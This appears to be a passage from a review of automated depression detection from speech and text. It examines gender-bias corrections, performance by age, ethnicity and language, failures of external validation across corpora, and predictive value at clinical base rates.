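corrected score = D(g, F(g, c)) − D(g, F(∅, ∅))

Here g is gender, c is the voice, F is the combined features, D is the decision score and ∅ is a missing input. A neural network cannot process a missing voice, so the model uses a constant learned during training instead. One small network predicts depression from gender alone, and a larger one uses gender and voice together. D is the logarithm of the sigmoid of their summed scores, where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

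In Hu and colleagues' training data, the log-odds of depression are −0.49 for women and −1.15 for men. As a simplified example, suppose a woman and a man both get a score of +1.0 from the larger network. Adding the log-odds gives totals of +0.51 for the woman and −0.15 for the man, so the model flags only the woman. If the scores for "depressed" and "not depressed" are equal and opposite, the subtraction cancels the gender-only part exactly. With a learned constant of zero, both people then score +1.0, and the model flags both.

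The same evidence then leads to the same decision for men and women. This favours equal error rates over having a score mean the same thing for both groups. But gender can still affect the result through the larger network.

| Model | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Other women flagged (of 17) | Other men flagged (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 5 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
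| NetVLAD | 6 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 3 |

Both models identified two more depressed men, the group on which they had performed worse. They also missed more depressed women than before, so STA still identified seven depressed people in total and NetVLAD identified 11 instead of 10. Overall, each model classified one more of the 47 people correctly.

The correction also went too far, so that men were flagged more often than women. The ratio of women's to men's flagging rates fell from 2.6 to 0.72 for STA and from 1.9 to 0.75 for NetVLAD. Both new ratios are outside the usual fairness range of 0.8 to 1.2. Sub-sampling came closer to equality on this measure.

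These changes may be due to chance. Even if the two extra men were the only men whose results changed in each model, two random changes would both favour the method one time in four. Hu and colleagues also leave out the simplest comparison, the same model without gender as an input, so it is unclear whether the subtraction does more than undo a problem that the input created.

### Measuring the gap with simple models

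Some researchers check for a gap without correcting it. Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, combined DAIC-WOZ with the new E-DAIC interviews and randomly set aside 54 people (24 women and 30 men) for testing. They trained three standard classifiers on sets of 15 speech measurements. They chose some of these sets using LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining predictions. LIME varies the inputs around one person's values and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributes.

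The best combination, a small neural network with measurements chosen by LIME, was 82% accurate, compared with 67% for labelling everyone as not depressed. It also beat versions trained on shuffled labels, did better on participants' voices than on Ellie's, and gave depressed and non-depressed people clearly different scores. The result may still be partly luck, because the next best system reached only 72% and the 95% confidence interval for 82% on 54 people runs from about 69% to 90%.

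To measure fairness, Estevez and colleagues divide a model's errors in each group by the errors it would make if it gave everyone in that group the more common label. The ratio was 0.64 for women and 0.40 for men, where lower is better. That is about six errors among the 24 women and three among the 30 men, or accuracies of roughly 73% and 89%. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The measure counts missed cases and false alarms equally, so it does not show whether the model missed depressed women or wrongly flagged women who were not depressed.

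The explanations help identify where gender might enter the model. Response time was the most important of the 15 measurements, but the set also includes three measures of pitch and two of vocal resonance, which can differ between women and men. A developer could remove or normalise these five and test the model again.

That test would need about 90 depressed women and 90 depressed men to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 0.70 for one gender and 0.50 for the other. E-DAIC has only 86 depressed participants in total. Until larger corpora exist, researchers could at least use leave-one-out evaluation on all 275 E-DAIC participants and publish the numbers of missed cases and false alarms for each gender, before and after the correction.

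## What is known about performance by age, ethnicity and language?

Gender is the only personal detail in the label files of DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, but some researchers have obtained the participants' ages. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) gives an average age in E-DAIC of 41.6 for depressed participants and 41.1 for the others. Estevez and colleagues report age groups for all 54 people in their combined test set, so ages are evidently available for the older DAIC-WOZ sessions too. The ages may come from a file called "metadata_mapped.csv" in USC ICT's E-DAIC download folder, which the manual does not mention.

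The two average ages are so close that a model would gain little by treating an older voice as a sign of depression. E-DAIC also provides little evidence about old age. The standard deviation is about 13 years, so if the ages roughly follow a bell curve, fewer than ten of the 275 participants were over 65.

E-DAIC has no race label either, according to *FAIR_XAI* (2026). *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023) surveyed datasets for recognising emotion and related states, and found that most of the papers describing them do not mention participants' ethnic or cultural background.

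*Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) lists gender as the only demographic attribute for the German recordings from AVEC 2013 and 2014. There appears to be no reliable analysis of those recordings by age. Even with individual ages, researchers could not use the recordings to study old age, because the oldest person in the parent collection was 63.

### Dividing 54 people into six groups

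Estevez and colleagues divided their test set into groups by both age and gender. The table shows the results for their best model. The counts of depressed people and errors are inferred from the published error ratios, and the error counts are averages over ten training runs.

| Group | People | Depressed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Women 30–45 | 8 | 4 | 3.3 |
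| Women over 45 | 10 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Men under 30 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Men 30–45 | 6 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Men over 45 | 17 | 2 | 1.1 |

They conclude that the model favours younger men and older women, but warn that the groups are small. The finding about older people comes largely from their measure, which divides a group's errors by the size of its smaller class. The model made about one error among the 17 older men and one among the 10 older women. The men's ratio is worse (0.55 against 0.37) only because two of the men were depressed, compared with three of the women. The model's plain accuracy was higher for older men than for any of the other five groups, though a model that flagged none of them as depressed would have been right about 15 of the 17.

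The official test sets are also too small to compare performance by age or ethnicity. The 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set include seven depressed women and seven depressed men, so splitting each sex into three age bands would leave two or three depressed people per group. If a model identified two of three, its sensitivity would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 94%. Splitting these groups further into four ethnic groups would leave an average of two people in each, depressed or not. The 56-person E-DAIC test set has about 13 women, or roughly four per age band.

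Comparing women and men requires about 90 depressed people per group. With six groups of that size, a study would need about 540 depressed people, or about 1,800 participants at the depression rate in DAIC-WOZ.

### Why an older voice could mislead a detector

Healthy people's voices change with age. Women's pitch usually falls, while men's tends to rise in later life. Older people also tend to speak more slowly, pause for longer and sound rougher. Slow speech, long pauses and, in the study of Chinese women, low pitch are also reported signs of depression. A detector trained mainly on people in their thirties and forties might therefore flag healthy older women as depressed.

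Illness adds to the overlap, since someone with dementia may pause to find a word or take a long time to answer, and Parkinson's disease can make speech quiet and monotonous. *The Role of Voice Analysis in Early Detection* (Tenajas and Miraut, 2025), a letter about one commercial voice tool, discusses neurodegenerative as well as mental disorders. If both kinds of disorder change the voice in similar ways, a detector trained only to separate depressed people from healthy ones would not have learned to tell the disorders apart.

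The labels are also harder to interpret in older people, because four of the eight PHQ-8 questions cover sleep, energy, appetite and slowness or restlessness, and heart or lung disease can affect all four. But depression in older people may also involve more bodily complaints and less obvious sadness, so a doctor who blames every one of these symptoms on physical illness will miss some cases.

Studies often exclude people whose data could answer this question. Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, excluded anyone with dementia, cerebrovascular disease or a chronic respiratory condition, along with smokers, snorers and people with a recent cold. These exclusions are a sensible way to isolate the effect of depression, but family doctors see patients from all of these groups.

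### Results by age in larger datasets

The best evidence on older adults comes from a US insurer and care system, Highmark Health. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a model from Ellipsis Health on 2,007 recorded calls between members and case managers. The model uses both words and sound. The case managers asked the PHQ-9 questions during the calls, and annotators marked those passages for removal before the model made its predictions.

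The company tuned the model on a development set of 1,336 calls and predicted scores for another 671 without seeing the answers. The table gives the mean absolute error and the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the PHQ-8 total and 0 for none.

| Age | People in blind set | Concordance, blind set | Error, blind set | Concordance, development set | Error, development set |
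|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or under | 183 | 0.57 | 3.93 | 0.58 | 3.91 |
| 40–64 | 344 | 0.47 | 4.32 | 0.55 | 4.00 |
| 65 or over | 144 | 0.61 | 3.62 | 0.58 | 3.77 |

The model performed at least as well on people aged 65 and over as on younger people. The dip in performance in middle age may be partly due to chance, since it almost disappears in the larger development set. These figures do not show whether the errors in each age group were mostly missed cases or false alarms.

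The paper's AUROCs should not count as evidence of equal performance. They are 0.81 for every subgroup in the blind set, whether by age, sex, type of call or social circumstances, even though one subgroup has only 51 people. Separate calculations would be very unlikely to all agree to two decimal places.

Karlin and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity, but they used postcodes to estimate social vulnerability, an index that includes poverty, unemployment and housing. From the least to the most vulnerable of four groups, concordance fell from 0.61 to 0.54, 0.47 and 0.44 in the blind set, and from 0.61 to 0.46 in the development set. They describe performance as maintained across subgroups, which is fair for age and sex (0.53 for women and 0.54 for men), but the decline with vulnerability appears in both sets and deserves follow-up. The most vulnerable groups were small, with 51 and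 102 people.

The calls also allow a rough check on the effect of physical illness, because some were with medical and surgical case managers rather than mental health ones. Concordance was about the same for both kinds of call in the development set (0.58 and 0.57) but lower for the medical calls in the blind set (0.46 against 0.55). The blind set had only 110 medical calls, so the effect of physical illness remains uncertain.

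A voice-only tool gave a different result for older people. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025, *Annals of Family Medicine*) tested a product from the company Kintsugi. Three of the five authors work for Kintsugi and own equity in it. The participants were adults in the United States and Canada, recruited through social media, who answered the question "How was your day?" and filled in the PHQ-9. The last column of the table is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

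| Group | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 71.9% (69.5–74.2) | 71.8% (69.6–73.9) | 0.44 |
| 60 or over | 63.4% (54.3–71.9) | 86.8% (81.6–91.0) | 0.50 |
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 68.9% (66.2–71.4) | 0.43 |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 83.9% (80.8–86.7) | 0.43 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 77.5% (72.8–81.8) | 0.45 |
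| Black or African American | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 75.9% (69.3–81.7) | 0.48 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 68.6% (60.1–76.3) | 0.49 |
| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 72.8% (70.0–75.4) | 0.43 |

The tool raised far fewer false alarms among older people than among younger people (13% against 28%), whereas it would have raised more if it mistook ageing for depression. It also missed a larger share of the older people who were depressed. The difference in false alarms is much too large to be chance, but the difference in sensitivity is less certain because only about 120 of the people aged 60 or over were depressed.

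Unequal rates of depression could explain this. The widths of the intervals imply that about 35% of the older participants were depressed, compared with 47% of the younger ones, so the model may have learned to treat an older voice as evidence against depression. In each age group, about seven in ten of the people the model flagged were depressed. The men's results fit this explanation too, and Mazur and colleagues suggest that a model could wrongly link a masculine voice to a lower chance of depression.

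J is about as high for the older group as for the younger one, so the tool can apparently distinguish depressed from non-depressed older people. Lowering the threshold for them would detect more of those with depression but also cause more false alarms. However, people aged 60 and over who answer an advert on Reddit or Facebook may be healthier than most older patients, and the study did not record other illnesses.

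The table also leaves out the one-fifth of participants for whom the tool gave no answer and recommended further evaluation. The *Supplemental material* (2025) shows that their average age was 36.0, compared with 37.3 for the whole validation set, and 9.9% were Black, compared with 9.4% of the whole set. The missing answers were therefore not concentrated among older or Black participants.

### Black and White Americans

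The strongest evidence of an ethnic difference comes from written text. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 people in the United States, half of them Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and gender balance.

Participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often if they were White, but not if they were Black. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' use did, so a lack of variation does not explain the result. Five of the 23 groups of negative words that Rai and colleagues linked to depression, including words for worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with severity only in White participants.

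They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts, using a similar amount of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Training posts | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 accounts for less than 2%. With over 400 people in each group, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Models that used embeddings instead of word counts showed the same pattern.

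Training on Black participants' posts did not help, so the usual remedy of collecting more data from the group on which a model performs poorly may not be enough on its own. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as tone or speech rate.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting better explains the result. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice have extra reason not to disclose mental illness there. This is a strong objection to applying the result to clinical interviews. Ellie asks people directly about their sleep and mood, and text models rely heavily on the answers. Still, a text model that counts uses of "I" as evidence of depression could be wrong about Black participants, and DAIC-WOZ users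 cannot check this.

The later speech results from Kintsugi show no such gap. The tool's sensitivity and specificity were both slightly higher for Black participants than for White ones, though the interval for sensitivity among Black participants extends down to 64%. This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' findings because the tool analyses the voice, not the words. The clearest ethnic difference in the table is in sensitivity, between Hispanic and Asian participants. Specificity differs in the opposite direction, which again looks more like a threshold problem than a failure to detect depression in one group.

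Speech measures can also behave differently across demographic groups. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* found that some measures related to symptoms very differently in White participants than in everyone else. Kintsugi's *dam-dataset* should allow more tests on depression, since it lists age, ethnicity and gender alongside the answers to each PHQ-9 question.

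### Language and accent

Few studies compare languages directly. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025) counted types of words in the speech of depressed and healthy people, including 65 English speakers from Northern Ireland, 108 Italian speakers and 68 Russian speakers. Such a comparison can show which verbal signs of depression recur across languages, but not how often a detector would be wrong in each.

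*Language-Agnostic Analysis of Speech Depression Detection* (2024) compared annotations of how speech sounded in English and in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The researchers expected substantial differences between the two languages but did not find them, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of judging such differences. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work equally well in both languages.

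Neither study measures the effect of accent. Kintsugi's recordings come from across the United States and Canada and include many accents, but Mazur and colleagues give no results by accent. The DAIC-WOZ label files do not include speakers' accents. Accent could affect text models as well as acoustic ones, because speech recognition errors give a text model the wrong words. Researchers could measure the effect of these errors by running the same text model on manual and automatic transcripts of the same speakers and comparing the model's errors for each accent.

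## Do the detectors work on other people and in other settings?

External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different dataset or setting. It is harder than an ordinary held-out test, where the test participants were usually recruited in the same way as the training participants and recorded with the same interviewer and equipment. A clinic that adopts a detector may differ from the developers' study in all of these respects.

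### Two near-perfect systems away from home

In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke tested two public systems on other corpora without retraining them or changing their thresholds. Both systems had near-perfect scores on their own corpora.

The first is a text model that Xia built for CMDC, the Chinese corpus of 78 people. A Chinese language model turns each answer into an embedding, and a logistic regression gives each answer a probability of depression. The system averages these probabilities over the interview and applies a threshold of 0.5 to decide the label. In a reproduction that used different participants for training and testing, it had an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUROC of about 0.98 on CMDC. The table shows its results on other corpora. PDCH, the corpus with Hamilton scale ratings, consists of Chinese clinical consultations.

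| Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, Hamilton 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, Hamilton 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Most of these macro-F1 scores equal what a model would get by giving everyone the same label. On E-DAIC, flagging all 275 people as depressed gives 0.238. The three PDCH scores fit a model that flagged nobody, with 9, 35 and 50 of the 62 people below the successive cut-offs. Their rise from 0.127 to 0.446 is therefore not evidence that the model works, because a stricter cut-off counts more people as not depressed. The MODMA score also fits a model that gave all 36 people the same label.

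The threshold of 0.5 failed on the new interviews. Every score fell on the same side of it, perhaps because the questions were different or the answers were longer. A clinic could reset the threshold using a few dozen labelled patients, as Lin did with 40 participants from DAIC-WOZ, but this only helps if the AUROC is clearly above 0.5.

On MODMA, a different threshold might improve the results. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.672 allows a Youden's J of about 0.25 at the best threshold. But with only 36 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.86, so the ranking may be no better than chance. At the two stricter PDCH cut-offs, the AUROC was below 0.5, and no threshold would help. Ishikawa and Duke treat these comparisons on small corpora as descriptive only.

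The failures on MODMA and PDCH may be due to the change in setting. Language cannot explain them, because the model and both corpora are Chinese. About two thirds of the people in CMDC are not depressed, whereas 53 of the 62 people in PDCH had at least mild symptoms, judging by their Hamilton scale scores. The model had learned to pick out depressed people from a mostly well group, but on PDCH it had to tell sicker patients from less sick ones.

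The second system, by Daly and Olukoya, combines an audio network with an Italian text model. It had a macro-F1 of 0.955 on ANDROIDS, the Italian corpus. Each cell below gives its macro-F1 elsewhere, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Tested on | Audio | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 0.647 (0.768) | 0.400 (0.288) | 0.400 (0.630) |
| PDCH | 0.472 (0.625) | 0.424 (0.468) | 0.503 (0.520) |
| MODMA | 0.390 (0.482) | 0.265 (0.378) | 0.265 (0.425) |
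| E-DAIC | 0.250 (0.518) | 0.243 (0.553) | 0.238 (0.524) |

The results in the text column deserve little weight because an Italian sentiment model can hardly process Chinese or English. Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding from its failure that text models fail in general.

The audio AUROC of 0.768 on CMDC is clearly better than chance, even with only 78 people, so something in the sound carried over from Italian to Chinese speakers. It could be depression or some feature of the recordings that both corpora share, such as patients and controls speaking in different rooms.

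On E-DAIC, both the ranking and the threshold failed. The combined system again flagged everyone, and its AUROC of 0.524 was so close to chance that a better threshold would barely help. ANDROIDS and E-DAIC differ in language, interviewer, population and label, so the result can't show which difference caused the failure. Separating the effect of language from that of setting would require the same interview in two languages, with the same recruitment and labels. The system's high score on ANDROIDS may not have reflected an ability to detect depression, since models given only the interviewers' side of those conversations scored 0.97 and 0.98.

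### Bridge2AI: eleven voice measurements and almost no signal

Sha and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They trained new models on Bridge2AI, a much larger voice dataset, to see whether the cues in earlier papers would hold up there. Its 833 participants came from specialty clinics and made their recordings in a variety of everyday environments. A depression score is available for 773 of them, of whom 100 (13%) screened positive. (The paper also lists 678 negatives, which is five too many.)

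They chose eleven measurements that had looked promising in earlier studies: speaking rate, pitch variability, jitter, two measures of how clear or noisy the voice is, two vocal resonances and the variability of four MFCCs. Speaking rate had the strongest correlation with depression, at only −0.08, though in the expected direction. In the Japanese clinic recordings, the correlation between speaking rate and severity was −0.38.

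The classifiers did no better. These are averages over several random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Time-series network | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

A detector that flagged nobody would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any of the four detectors. The time-series network could learn its training data. When Sha and colleagues trained it to predict loneliness, its J reached 0.79 on the training recordings after ten passes but averaged −0.11 on new people.

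For these measurements and these models, the null result is fairly convincing. The standard deviation of J between seeds was at most 0.10 for depression, so a real J of 0.4 or 0.5 would have been hard to miss. The result is much weaker evidence about speech in general. Sha and colleagues did not use the participants' words or try a pretrained speech encoder such as WavLM. The time-series network used a closed speech task, in which people do not choose what to say, and was trained on fewer than 100 depressed people.

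Patients at specialty clinics may also have other illnesses that affect the voice, and these could hide a difference that would show up in a comparison with healthy volunteers. The result may therefore not apply to healthier groups, but a detector for clinics would have to work on such patients.

Sha and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier, which used measurements of timbre, also picked up a hint of a signal in the same dataset, with a J of 0.11 without leakage. That is too weak to be of practical use, but it is another reason to read "no reliable evidence" as applying to what they tried. They say that their findings do not mean speech lacks practical relevance.

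### More favourable results

Four other studies report better figures on people who were not in the training data. The sensitivity and specificity for Mazur and colleagues combine their two age groups and exclude the fifth of participants for whom the tool gave no result.

| Study | People tested | Reference standard | Input | Sensitivity / specificity | Youden's J | Company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
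| Menne and colleagues | 39 in Oldenburg, Germany | Clinicians' diagnosis | Sound and words | 0.95 / 0.32 | 0.27 | ki:elements: author affiliation and analysis software |
| Karlin and colleagues | 671 callers to a US insurer | PHQ-8, asked during the call | Sound and words | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.44 | Ellipsis Health: co-authors, own model, ran the analysis |
| Mazur and colleagues | About 3,400 in the US and Canada | PHQ-9 self-report | Sound | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.45 | Kintsugi: own product, three of five authors |
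| Otani and colleagues, women | 36 in Brazil | MINI interview | Sound | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.84 | Infinity Doctor's and Eólas: author affiliations |
| Otani and colleagues, men | 35 in Brazil | MINI interview | Sound | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.57 | As above |

The August 2026 study by Menne and colleagues is the cleanest test of moving a detector between sites, in this case two German clinics. At both, psychologists and psychiatrists diagnosed the participants, who told a tablet the same two stories in German, one positive and one negative. The researchers trained the model on 96 people in Aachen, where an earlier version had reached an AUROC of 0.93. In Oldenburg, the model reached 0.63 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.75). It flagged 19 of the 20 patients but also 13 of the 19 healthy people.

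Shimmer, the irregularity in loudness, is a likely reason. In the negative story it averaged 12.7% for healthy people in Aachen and 14.7% for patients, so a model trained there would learn to associate high shimmer with depression. In Oldenburg the healthy people averaged 16.9%, more than the patients in either city. A threshold that worked in Aachen would flag most of these healthy people as depressed. Aachen used an iPad and Oldenburg a Samsung tablet, neither clinic fixed the distance to the microphone, and the Oldenburg participants were over ten years older on average.

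Menne and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt their claim that the MFCCs are among the robust markers. In the positive story, the first coefficient averaged 85 for healthy people and 102 for patients in Aachen, but 105 for healthy people and 102 for patients in Oldenburg. The pooled difference between patients and controls therefore comes from Aachen. Results for utterance length also differed between the sites. In the negative story, its correlation with the BDI-II score was 0.43 in Aachen and −0.23 in Oldenburg.

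The speech model also scored lower than two simpler methods. Age, sex and years of education alone gave an AUROC of 0.67, and the BDI-II questionnaire gave 0.82. When Menne and colleagues removed the effects of age and education from the speech measurements, their model's AUROC fell to 0.59, with an interval that includes chance. Because the study had only 39 people, the intervals for all these results overlap.

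They see more promise in combining speech with the questionnaire, because this raised sensitivity from 0.55 to 0.70. But specificity fell from 1.00 to 0.84, so Youden's J barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54. A clinic might get a similar gain in sensitivity and loss of specificity by lowering the questionnaire's cut-off, without recording anyone.

The largest favourable result in real care comes from Karlin and colleagues, who tested Ellipsis Health's model on routine insurance calls. The model had an AUROC of 0.81 on the blind set at the PHQ-8 cut-off of 10, and a mean absolute error of 4.06 points. Going by the spread of the scores, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about five points. The study's strengths are its blind test, its use of routine calls and its large sample.

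However, this was only partly an external test. Ellipsis Health had trained the model on its own data but then tuned it on other calls from the same insurer, and the same pool of 46 case managers made the calls in both the tuning and test sets. The text half of the model also took the case manager's words as input. The case manager knew the answers by the end of the questionnaire, so anything they said afterwards about treatment or support could reveal the score. Errors in separating the two speakers also sometimes interfered with removing the questionnaire. The paper does not report how well the model performs on the case managers' words alone, which would show how much this matters.

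Karlin and colleagues also suggest that the model may sometimes be right when the questionnaire is wrong. They asked five therapists to listen to 42 calls in which the two differed by at least two severity bands, and the therapists agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. But the therapists, like the model, had only the part of each call without the questionnaire section, so they may have agreed with the model because both were missing the same information.

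Mazur and colleagues, in *Annals of Family Medicine*, tested Kintsugi's online voice tool on far more people than any other study here. The tool reached a J of about 0.45 from the sound of the voice alone, which is the strongest evidence against reading the Bridge2AI result as proof that the voice carries no information. However, the study did not use a diagnostic interview. The tool also left a fifth of participants unclassified, which makes the result much less impressive for a clinic that needs an answer for everybody.

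**Brazilian voice messages.** Otani and colleagues report the highest figures. They trained on 86 people and tested on 74 others, whom different psychiatrists had recruited and interviewed. Participants used their own phones. The training data had an obvious flaw, because patients' messages had been sent to their doctors or secretaries while the patients were unwell, whereas controls chose messages from their daily lives. But everyone in the test group did the same two tasks, counting from one to ten and describing the past week, so a model that had learned only to recognise messages to doctors should have gained little from it.

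The women's result comes from descriptions of the past week, and the men's from counting. The model was right about 33 of 36 women, an accuracy of 92% with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. Otani and colleagues tried seven models on each task, and these results are the best for each sex on the test recordings, which favours lucky results. The cut-offs may also have been chosen on the test recordings, since the paper describes them as separating the groups "as optimally as possible". The headline AUCs of 91.9% and 78.3% equal the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so they are really balanced accuracies at one threshold.

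Even so, chance and selection probably do not fully explain the results. On the women's descriptions of their week, even the worst of the seven models had a balanced accuracy of 83%. But the comparison was easy, because it set outpatients who averaged 26 on a clinician-rated depression scale against volunteers with no mental disorder.

### The Houston system rated actors

In a September 2026 release carried by Targeted News Service, the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston announced an AI system that can evaluate mental health "at nearly the same accuracy as a team of psychiatrists". The paper describing it appeared in npj Mental Health Research. According to GeekWeek's Polish news report *AI coraz lepiej radzi sobie z psychiatrią. Wyniki na poziomie lekarzy*, researchers in Houston and at Yale combined Qwen3-Omni, a pretrained model that can process video and sound, with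 their own software.

The videos showed actors playing prepared cases, among them schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder of varying severity. The system and teams of psychiatrists rated each actor on ten criteria, including mood, manner of speaking, delusions and suicidal thoughts. GeekWeek reports that the system made errors on some individual criteria, such as appearance and subtle movements, but that its overall assessment was close to the psychiatrists'.

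Correctly describing an actor's portrayal of depression is different from detecting depression in a patient. An actor tries to make the symptoms visible, whereas a real patient may hide low mood or speak slowly for some other reason. Using actors is a reasonable way to check whether a system can describe video and audio as a psychiatrist would, and it avoids recording vulnerable people, but it doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity for depressed patients.

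### Why the results differ so much

The same detector can score differently depending on how severe the symptoms are in the depressed and non-depressed groups. Suppose a detector's output is a person's true PHQ-8 total plus a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its AUROC is 0.92 when it separates patients who score 18 from volunteers who score 2, but 0.67 when the two groups score 12 and 7. The average BDI-II gap between patients and controls was 22 points in Aachen and 14 in Oldenburg, which may explain part of the fall from 0.93 to 0.63. Many studies that use clinicians' diagnoses, including those on ANDROIDS and MODMA, make the easier comparison between patients and volunteers with few symptoms.

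A screening programme would include many people between these extremes. The insurer's callers covered the whole range of scores, which makes its result more impressive than the AUROC alone suggests. The callers also talked about their health with someone whose job was to ask about it, and the model had their words as well as their voices. On E-DAIC, too, nearly all the accuracy came from the words.

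Kintsugi's voice-only tool did about as well as the insurer's system, while the voice models on Bridge2AI found almost nothing, so whether a model uses words or sound cannot fully explain the results. The Kintsugi and Bridge2AI models also differed in the amount of training data and in the speech task, since the Kintsugi participants answered an open question about their day. But the effect of the task is not consistent. In Brazil, the best result for women came from describing the week and the best for men from counting, though with about 16 depressed people of each sex, this could easily be chance.

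Recording conditions can raise or lower a model's score. If patients are recorded in a hospital room and controls at home, a model can score very well on that corpus by learning to tell the rooms apart. If both groups use the same equipment but the next clinic uses different equipment, as in Oldenburg, the model can fail there even if it had learned something about depression. Menne and colleagues suggest adding artificial noise and echo during training, and choosing measurements that stay stable between sites. They did neither, and choosing stable measurements requires recordings from several sites before development starts.

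Finally, whether a prediction counts as an error depends on the label. In the insurer's calls, the PHQ-8 answers came from the same conversation as the speech, so both reflected the person's state that day, while a diagnosis lasts longer. Nine of the 20 patients in Oldenburg fell below the BDI-II model's threshold, perhaps because treatment had started to work. If one of them sounded well, a speech model that classified that patient as not depressed would still be wrong according to the diagnosis. Changing the questionnaire can also matter, as it did for the pregnant women whose recordings Kintsugi's model ranked no better than chance against the PHQ-8.

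Recording the same patients repeatedly on the same equipment would remove several of these problems, because each patient could be compared with their own earlier recordings. In *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026) plan to analyse speech from medical interviews in Spain, both to diagnose depression and to monitor it over time. They describe the existing evidence as mostly cross-sectional, with too few patients who speak languages other than English.

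## What follows when such a prediction informs a clinical decision?

Even if a detector kept its accuracy when used in a family practice, a larger share of its flags would be wrong, because a smaller share of the patients are depressed.

On E-DAIC, the leave-one-out model in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82%. Of its 88 flags, 54 were correct, a positive predictive value of 61%. The table shows what the same error rates would produce among 1,000 patients.

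| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 19 | 171 | 16% |
| 10% | 63 | 37 | 162 | 28% |
| 20% | 126 | 74 | 144 | 47% |
| 31% (as in E-DAIC) | 196 | 116 | 124 | 61% |

A base rate of 10% is reasonable for a general population, since 8.6% of respondents in the large US telephone survey scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. At that rate, a flag raises a patient's chance of screening positive from 10% to 28%, so nearly three out of four flags are false alarms. The absence of a flag lowers the chance to about 5%.

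These figures are probably optimistic, because detectors have often done worse on new people. Wiley and colleagues' pregnancy model is the worst case. A flag from it multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.02, so at a base rate of 12% its positive predictive value was 12.2%.

### Who is missed

Overall figures can hide a large difference in how well the detector works for women and men. In this invented example, the 1,000 patients are 500 women, 60 of them depressed, and 500 men, 40 of them depressed. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.75 for women and 0.45 for men, and a specificity of 0.76 for women and 0.88 for men.

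| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 60 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Missed | 15 | 22 |
| Wrongly flagged | 106 | 55 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 25% |

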